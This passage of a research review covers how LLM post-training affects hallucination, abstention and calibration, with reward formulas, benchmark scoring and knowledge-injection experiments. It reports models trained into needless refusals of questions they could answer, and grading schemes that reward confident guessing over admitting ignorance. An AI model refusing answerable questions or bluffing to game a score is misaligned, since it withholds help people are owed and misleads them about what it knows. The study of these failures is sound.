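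Llama also gave fewer wrong answers on the question sets it hadn't trained on. On real Google queries, its correct answers stayed at about 44 percent while its wrong ones fell from 49.2 to 30.9 percent. On the hardest set, where questions require several steps, wrong answers fell from 64.7 to 16.0 percent and correct ones from 10.5 to 8.2 percent.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models on grade-school maths. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3 percent of the problems and solved only 2.4 percent, while the three-way RL model declined 2.7 percent and solved 84.6 percent. But ordinary SFT, with no refusals in its data, also cut the share of solved problems from 83.0 to 16.3 percent, whereas SFT on the model's own written-out reasoning kept it at 79.5 percent. Training on bare answers had therefore probably stopped the models from working through problems. The R-Tuning model may have been right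 to decline many of the problems, since it could no longer solve them.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the break-even point. The researchers tried three values on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
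| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

These figures allow a rough check on whether models behave as the arithmetic predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 should remove answers with a 50 to 75 percent chance of being right. It removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 of wrong ones, so about 63 percent of the removed answers were right, which is within the predicted range. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 should remove answers with a 25 to 50 percent chance of being right, but only about 13 percent of those removed were right. At a reward of −0.5, the model was apparently still making many guesses with a lower expected reward than abstaining.

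### Rewards that depend on the question

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also makes the reward for abstaining adjustable, for medical and maths questions. Other recent methods vary this reward from question to question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success for abstaining. It adjusts the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too much or too little across a batch.

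If the estimate is accurate, this reward creates the same incentive as a fixed three-way reward. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 1 − p, so answering is better by 2p − 1. With fixed rewards of +1, −1 and 0, answering is also better by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Any advantage must come from the batch adjustment or from steadier training. Wei and colleagues tried something similar by giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered their overall score, which they attribute to labels that become outdated as the model learns.

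Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sort questions by two properties. They sample six answers per question and count the fact as known if at least one is correct. They also compute the semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as the meanings diverge. Together these give four states:

| | All six answers agree | The answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | Known, consistent | Known, inconsistent |
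| None is correct | Unknown, consistent | Unknown, inconsistent |

The researchers describe the state in the prompt and fine-tune the model to give the correct answer. They then use RL with a reward of +2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state, plus 1 if the answer is correct. A separate model predicts the state of new questions, and another revises the answers using Wikipedia passages.

On three sets of questions like those in training, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 74.3 percent of the questions it knew, compared with 61.5 percent after ordinary SFT. On a set from a different source, the share rose only from 66.5 to 68.0 percent. Most of the gain on the first three sets came from describing the state in the prompt during SFT, which alone raised the share to 72.3 percent. RL added another 1.5 points.

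However, FAITH doesn't appear to teach abstention. The reward's term for the state depends only on the question, so it is the same whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. The rest of the reward is 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, which favors guessing. The published scores also suggest this. The study's "truthfulness" score is the share of all questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused. In all three versions of FAITH, Mistral 7B's score on trivia questions was 0.696 times the share of known questions it answered correctly. One would expect a constant ratio if the model hardly ever declined an unknown question. Dong and colleagues don't report how often it declined, or how many refusals were needless. FAITH is better seen as a way to help a model produce facts it recalls unreliably.

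### When a model stops answering altogether

A reward that makes abstaining better than guessing can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer led to so much abstention early in training that the model never recovered. GRPO reinforces a refusal whenever all the other answers in its group are wrong, which is common early in training. The model then learns to decline before it has sampled enough correct answers to learn which questions it can get right.

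Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may not escape from this state. They give +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the break-even point at λ/(1+λ). Let a be the probability that the model answers at all, and v the internal score that determines it, so that a = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. For a question that the model would get right with probability p, training pushes v by

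$$a(1-a)\,\big[(1+\lambda)\,p-\lambda-\beta\,(v-v_0)\big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the average reward for answering. The last comes from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, where v<sub>0</sub> is the score before training and β is the strength of the penalty. But the whole bracket is multiplied by a(1 − a), which is close to zero once the model almost never answers. At that point, both the reward for answering and the pull back to the starting model have little effect.

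If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would rise for questions the model can answer and fall for the rest. But in a real network, questions share weights, so if the training data contains many questions on which answering loses points, training on them can lower v for all the others.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which always answering would lose points. They tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of these refusals were needless. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the median fell just as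 fast and stayed low for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

GRPO can also cancel the developer's chosen penalty for wrong answers, λ, when the model rarely answers. A group of G responses then typically contains at most one answer, and the rest are refusals with a reward of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer a score of +√(G−1) if it is right and −√(G−1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A developer who sets λ to 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is at least 82 percent sure, but when answers are this rare, training encourages it to answer at 51 percent.

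It is unclear how often real training meets these conditions. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that, on those models' training data, answering may have earned a positive reward on average. This may not fully explain the result, because without documents, the version of Llama that answered every CRAG test question got only 42.8 percent right, which loses points under the three-way reward. Another difference is that Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they haven't tested refusals in free text.

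Their solution is to take abstention out of training. The model must always answer and report its confidence. It earns one reward for being correct and another for reporting a confidence close to its real chance of being right. The developer then chooses a confidence threshold, and the finished system withholds answers that fall below it. Because the model always reports a confidence, the factor a(1 − a) never appears.

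The reward for correctness has to outweigh the reward for accurate confidence, or a model could score higher by deliberately getting hard questions wrong. Under the scoring rule for confidence, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence loses an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence loses nothing.

With this method, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47 to about 80 percent during training, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98 percent of questions, with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a linear probe, so they have not shown that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

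## How is calibration measured, and what does post-training do to it?

A model can write "90 percent sure" beside an answer that it gives in only half of its samples. Any measurement of calibration therefore depends on where the confidence figure comes from. Researchers use four main sources:

- **Token probabilities.** On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model gives to the token "B" is its confidence in option B. This works less well for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that split the probability of one answer.
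- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers the same question many times, and its confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". P(True) falls between this and token probabilities, because the researcher asks whether an answer is true but reads the probability of the reply.
- **The choice to answer.** If the instructions say to answer only when at least 75 percent sure, each answer implies a confidence of 75 percent or more.

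### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that are correct against the model's stated confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The group of answers given with 90 percent confidence falls below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there. The 20 percent group lies above it, so the model is underconfident there.

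Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts N answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B<sub>m</sub> by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. The Brier score is instead the average squared difference between each confidence f<sub>i</sub> and the outcome o<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

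$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.01. The total for the table is 25.3, so the Brier score is 0.253. Lower scores are better on both measures.

ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model got 61 answers right, so its ECE would be zero if it had said "61 percent" every time, although a user couldn't tell from that which answers to trust. Its ECE would also be zero if it had kept its three groups and said 70, 60 and 40 percent. The Brier score distinguishes the two cases, at 0.238 for the constant figure and 0.225 for the three group figures.

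Both scores also depend on which questions are asked. Benchmark designers often keep the questions that current models get wrong, and on such a set even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident.

### Calibrated to the truth, or faithful to the base model?

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Under Meta's principle, the model should also answer the questions that its base model could answer and decline the rest. Suppose the base model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions by some stated test, and the post-trained model behaves as follows.

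| | Tuned model answers | Tuned model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model knows | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Base model doesn't know | 15 | 25 | 40 |

A tuned model might needlessly refuse 5 questions and answer 70, including 15 that are beyond the base model's knowledge. If it gets those 15 wrong and the other 55 right, and says "79 percent" with every answer, it is almost perfectly calibrated, since 55/70 is 78.6 percent. Yet for 20 questions, it made the wrong choice about whether to answer.

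A researcher can't see this from the totals alone. Another model might answer all 60 known questions but get 5 wrong because fine-tuning damaged those facts, and invent answers to 10 of the unknown ones. It would also have 55 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 30 refusals, but none of the refusals would be needless. This second model needs protection against forgetting, while the first needs better training in when to answer. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the base model on the same questions, which public benchmarks generally don't do.

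### From GPT-4 to current open models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It plots GPT-4's confidence in the answer options of multiple-choice questions against how often those options were correct. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence matches accuracy, but after reinforcement learning they are clearly farther from it.

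The comparison covers one model and one source of confidence, and it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these effects in six open models. They gave MMLU exam questions to each base model, to its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, and to the post-trained version in the usual chat format. The last three columns show ECE, based on token probabilities.

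| Model | Accuracy, base → chat (%) | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

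Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated, and most of the loss of calibration came from the training. The loss varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B is still fairly well calibrated, whereas Gemma 3 4B is wrong 42 percent of the time and has an ECE of 0.42, as expected of a model that assigns almost 100 percent confidence to every answer.

Asking the models to state a percentage didn't help. The researchers proposed each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat versions. Since only a quarter of the proposed answers are right, an ECE of 0.61 is consistent with an average stated confidence of 86 percent.

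Confidence also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. When the same answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply rather than in the user's message, stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which reduced ECE by 0.18 on average. But three of every four proposed answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would improve the score. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, where most of a good model's answers are right.

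*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) tested 31 models from 10 families on factual questions and found that base models consistently beat their instruction-tuned versions. Higher accuracy on MMLU after post-training therefore doesn't necessarily mean better recall.

### Calibration over meanings

Most real answers are free text, for which a single token's probability is no use. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, measured agreement among samples instead. A model answers each question 50 times at temperature 1, and a function B sorts the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The probability of meaning k for question x is the total probability of all the strings z that express it:

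$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of the most common meaning among its answers. Among questions where a calibrated model's confidence is 70 percent, that meaning is right 70 percent of the time.

The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, though less accurate.

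The pre-training loss may explain why base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. Suppose a model assigns 70 percent probability to its top-ranked meaning for each question in a group, but is right on only 60 percent of them. If we treat all other meanings as one alternative, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60 percent would cut the loss to 0.673. Pre-training minimises this loss, so it should find such an easy improvement.

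This requires the model to have some estimate of where its answer is heading before it starts. It produces one token at a time, so to make every "Paris" answer a little less likely, it has to adjust its first token. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the mix of answers a model would give. Models whose mix was easy to predict were also better calibrated. The researchers have proved only that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it has no improvement of this kind left to make. The claim that pre-training finds these improvements rests on weaker proofs and on the experiments.

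The theory doesn't guarantee calibration when training doesn't minimise prediction loss. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most useful comparison is among three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This fits the prediction from Gao's imitation argument that, after SFT, sampling several answers can still reveal a guess. After preference training or RL, agreement among samples is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer.

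However, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps made it worse in almost every experiment. The Alpaca dataset, whose examples are repetitive, weakened calibration the most, while fine-tuning with LoRA weakened it less. This is compatible with the Apple theory, which applies only if the model has a low loss on new questions as well as on its training examples. Many passes through a small dataset can lower the training loss while raising the loss on new questions.

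Limiting SFT to known facts doesn't guarantee good calibration either. If a developer keeps only questions that the base model answers correctly, every example reinforces the model's most probable answer. A model that was 80 percent sure of each answer would learn to be nearly certain, and might become equally confident on questions where its most probable answer is wrong. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) examines how prior knowledge leads to poor calibration.

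### Why reinforcement learning raises confidence

Suppose three towns have a 40, 35 and 25 percent chance of being a painter's birthplace, and the model earns 1 point for naming the right one. It is right 34.5 percent of the time if it samples the towns in those proportions (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²), and 40 percent of the time if it always names the first. RL therefore favours always naming the first town, and the samples then all give the same answer even though it has a 40 percent chance of being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the general point that maximising average reward can concentrate a model's probability on a single output.

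*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked this process in Qwen3 8B, trained with GRPO on maths problems and rewarded only for correct answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from answer to answer. Accuracy improved, but confidence was also very high on wrong answers.

One remedy, close to that of Che and colleagues, is to subtract a penalty S, such as the Brier score, for inaccuracy in the confidence q that the model reports:

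$$R=\mathbb{1}[y=y^{*}]-S\big(q,\,\mathbb{1}[y=y^{*}]\big)$$

Here y is the model's answer and y\* is the correct one. The evidence is mixed on whether this kind of training reduces accuracy. In the Qwen3 experiments, existing methods for improving calibration also lowered accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which applies its calibration reward after the model has finished reasoning, reports no loss of accuracy. The model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. The researchers conclude that the base model already had the underlying signal, and that training made the model better at putting it into words.

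*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared the stated confidence of reasoning models with that of similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 settings, including on factual questions where both kinds of model were about equally accurate. The paper attributes this to the way reasoning models consider alternatives and adjust their confidence as they go.

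Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning made agreement among samples a worse guide to correctness on maths problems, and that base models became underconfident. For example, the most common answer might be right but appear in only half the samples, with the rest scattered over many wrong answers. This is consistent with the theory, since a model can't predict which answer it will reach before it has worked through the steps. A developer who wants a confidence figure from a reasoning model may therefore do better to ask the model for one than to count samples, at least on problems with many steps.

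### What changes inside the model?

Post-training could harm calibration by damaging the model's internal representation of what is true, or by changing only how the model turns that representation into answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the internal states of base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To find where Llama stores a fact, researchers gave its base and post-trained versions pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded each model's internal states for the true statement, then copied them one at a time into the same model while it processed the false one. If a copied state pushed the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position in the network mattered for the fact. The maps of these positions were nearly identical for the two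 versions, with correlations of 0.98 or more. However, the researchers set the weaker half of the scale to zero, which probably made the maps look more alike than they are.

States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training evidently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

The researchers also looked for a "truthfulness direction", the difference between the average internal state for true statements and the average for false ones. Post-training hardly changed it. Applied to the post-trained Llama's internal states, a classifier built from the base model's direction correctly labeled 95.9 percent of statements about cities as true or false, slightly more than one built from the post-trained model's own direction.

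So the signal of truth survives, at least for simple statements about cities, translations or chemical elements. The experiments don't show whether it survives for the obscure facts on which models hallucinate. The researchers found a large change in the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests, but did not look at refusals caused by a lack of knowledge.

The researchers could not explain the change in confidence. The base and post-trained models had largely the same "entropy neurons", with similar properties. These neurons were the obvious candidates because they make the model's distribution over next tokens sharper or flatter without changing the tokens' ranking.

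### Does grading teach models to guess?

Vempala developed the theoretical work mentioned earlier with Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. In a 2025 paper, they offer an explanation of why hallucinations survive post-training. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

Their account of pre-training concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. For a model trained on N examples, they prove that, with high probability,

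$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;\text{share of facts seen exactly once}\;-\;\delta\;-\;\text{small terms}$$

If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share seen once is a classical estimate of how much a sample has missed. δ measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between the model and the training text in how much probability they give to the statements to which the model assigns high probability. Pre-training keeps δ small, for much the same reason as in the Apple theory.

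A model that makes no errors on such facts must therefore be miscalibrated in this sense. One example is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. So post-training that teaches a model to abstain has to move it away from the distribution of its training text, and losing this kind of calibration isn't always a fault.

The same paper attributes the errors that remain to benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each answer correctly the 55 questions they know on a 100-question test. If one declines the other 45, it scores 55. If the other guesses on them with a 10 percent chance of being right each time, its expected score is 59.5.

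Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent (the paper misprints the 3 as 2). At a target of 50 percent, the guesser's score falls to 19 and the honest model's stays at 55.

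Earlier benchmarks also penalised wrong answers, but usually didn't tell the model the size of the penalty. If the target is stated, a single model can adapt to any target. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer may be best for some users, and one that guesses more may be best for others. The researchers want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of software repair, to adopt this scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

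The incentive is real, but the paper doesn't show how much of the problem it causes. Developers choose their own training rewards, and in experiments by Wei and colleagues, a reward for abstaining removed many wrong answers and lowered accuracy by only about one point, so a developer who used it would lose little on a leaderboard. Overconfidence also has other sources. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct, and this would continue even if benchmarks scored abstention differently.

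Stated confidence targets also can't help a model that misjudges its chances of being right, as Llama 3.1 70B did in Meta's ConfQA study. If told to answer only when it is more than 75 percent confident, an overconfident model would still answer many questions on which its real chance of being right is lower. The scoring would reveal this overconfidence, but correcting it would require another method.

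Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date counts as wrong whether it is off by a day or a century. A biography with one false claim is hard to classify, and a model can express doubt without saying "I don't know", by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. The authors work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Models can't search, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i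 incorrect and a abstentions, the two main measures are

$$\text{Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The model in the two-by-two table would have an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 15/45, or 33 percent. This rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39 percent accuracy but a hallucination rate of 81 percent, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a higher index, about −6, despite only 16 percent accuracy, because its hallucination rate was 26 percent.

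Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' standings with 33 in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 later that year. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current standings, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The firm removed saturated questions for this version in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise isn't due to an easier test. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

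One can work out the number of wrong answers from the accuracy and the index. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Index | Wrong answers (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 4.8 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 20 | 37 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 43 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 67 | 12 | 57 |

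Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, mainly because it can answer more questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. The comparison is slightly unfair because the question sets differ and the questions Fable 5.2 misses are probably harder. Even so, most of the progress at the top of this table is in knowledge, with little sign that the models have become better at judging when to abstain.

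Other current models abstain much more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8 percent, but it is a very small model that presumably declines most questions. A low hallucination rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA, which included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing duplicates and doubtful answers and favouring questions that leading models got wrong. Their main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to

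$$F_1=\frac{2C}{N+A}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the launch in September 2025 with an F1 of 55.6 percent, ahead of GPT-5. But F1 only weakly discourages guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator, so it raises the score if that chance is more than half the current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that threshold was about 28 percent, compared with 50 percent on AA-Omniscience.

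*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another test of factual accuracy, ranks models by plain accuracy on its closed-book questions, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. It also reports accuracy on attempted questions, but a model can raise that score by answering only the questions it is most confident about.

Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which can change after publication. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Fortune (2026) reported from archived copies that a few hours later the figure was 2 percent, and the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. A hallucination rate is also hard to interpret without its denominator.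 Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience make up 12 percent of all questions, about 13 percent of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, and 57 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

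## Can facts be added after pre-training without this damage?

Self-distillation is the main challenge to the rule against adding facts. Kaplan and colleagues used it to cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and their model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### Staying close to an earlier copy

In self-distillation, the researchers first fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts alone, which teaches it the question format. They freeze a copy of the result. Then they train on the full mixture of known and unknown facts and add a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the copy's:

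$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{copy}}_j/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\Big)$$

L<sub>task</sub> is the usual next-token loss, and n is the number of token positions in the batch. z<sub>j</sub> contains the model's raw scores for every possible token at position j, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the temperature τ sharpens or flattens both distributions. The penalty uses only the training examples, so a developer doesn't need the pre-training data or a list of facts to protect.

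The penalty need not stop the model from learning new facts, even though the frozen copy doesn't know them. Suppose the copy gives Greece a 5 percent probability as the location of Bergadena, and Italy 30 percent. With λ and τ both set to 1, the total loss on this question is lowest halfway between the copy's distribution and complete certainty in the training answer, Greece. Greece then gets 52.5 percent and Italy 15. The model answers "Greece", but training stops raising its probability at that point, whereas ordinary SFT keeps raising it towards 100 percent. With the settings that Kaplan and colleagues used (λ = 1, τ = 0.5), the new answer still gets at least half the probability. The method may therefore leave a model only moderately confident in its new facts, but they did not measure this.

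The method also worked on the two larger models, which kept about 95 percent of their held-out facts, compared with 85 or 86 percent under ordinary SFT.

In another experiment with invented place names, the researchers applied the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability at each position, about 0.05 percent of the vocabulary. This worked as well as the full penalty, while applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing. Apparently, it is enough to preserve the relative probabilities the model gives to plausible answers.

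### Restricting the weights instead

Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with methods that restrict which weights change or by how much. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy at the end of training, using the best setting they found for each of the four methods from weight decay to LoRA.

| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
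| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights) | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty for distance from earlier weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in the weights that matter most for older tasks. Finding those weights normally requires the older data, but the researchers used a sample of known facts instead. A much stronger penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9 percent, but the model learned only 44.4 percent of the new facts. The associative-memory model offers a reason for this poor trade-off: the penalty limits the size of weight changes but not their direction, and a small change in the wrong direction can still move the model's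 answer for Milan towards Greece.

Updating only the attention layers could instead let a developer follow Meta's rule without first sorting the data into known and unknown facts. A model trained this way learned the question format, getting 94.6 percent of the known training questions right, but it learned almost none of the new facts and kept the old ones. However, the evidence is inconsistent. According to another passage in the same paper, updating all the attention layers' weights does not protect old facts, and a developer must update only one of the four weight matrices in each layer.

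The experiment measured only lost facts, so it also isn't clear what such a model does with a question it can't answer. By Gao's imitation argument, training on 8,000 correct answers that the model never stored should teach it to guess.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

To see whether the results hold for more realistic data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the base model reliably answered, and used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the quality of responses to 200 instructions. Self-distillation used the Alpaca data without sorting its facts.

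| Model | Responses preferred by the judge (%) | Known facts at the end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Both remedies left the model with more known facts than ordinary SFT did, and self-distillation did so with no sign of worse responses. But the differences are small. Self-distillation's 5.7-point advantage over ordinary SFT is about 13 questions, and the preference score for the base model alone varied by 2 points between runs.

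Early stopping also compared well with self-distillation. After three epochs, ordinary SFT had the highest factual accuracy of any run, at 86.9 percent. Its accuracy fell to 80.3 percent after the fourth epoch, which gave the best responses. Self-distillation's main practical advantage here is that developers don't have to find the right time to stop.

### Teaching a document by rewriting it

These experiments concern facts that fit in a short answer. A company that wants a model to learn its manuals might instead use continued pre-training, which is ordinary next-token training on new documents. Doing this before post-training can add facts without breaking Meta's rule.

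Simply training a model on new documents works badly when there are few of them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5 percent of the questions correctly before training on the texts and fewer afterwards. Training on many paraphrases of the texts helped, but further paraphrases soon added little.

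Their own method, EntiGraph, first has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document. GPT-4 then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related in that document, and repeats this for other pairs and triples. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the original documents, and training on them raised accuracy to 56.2 percent.

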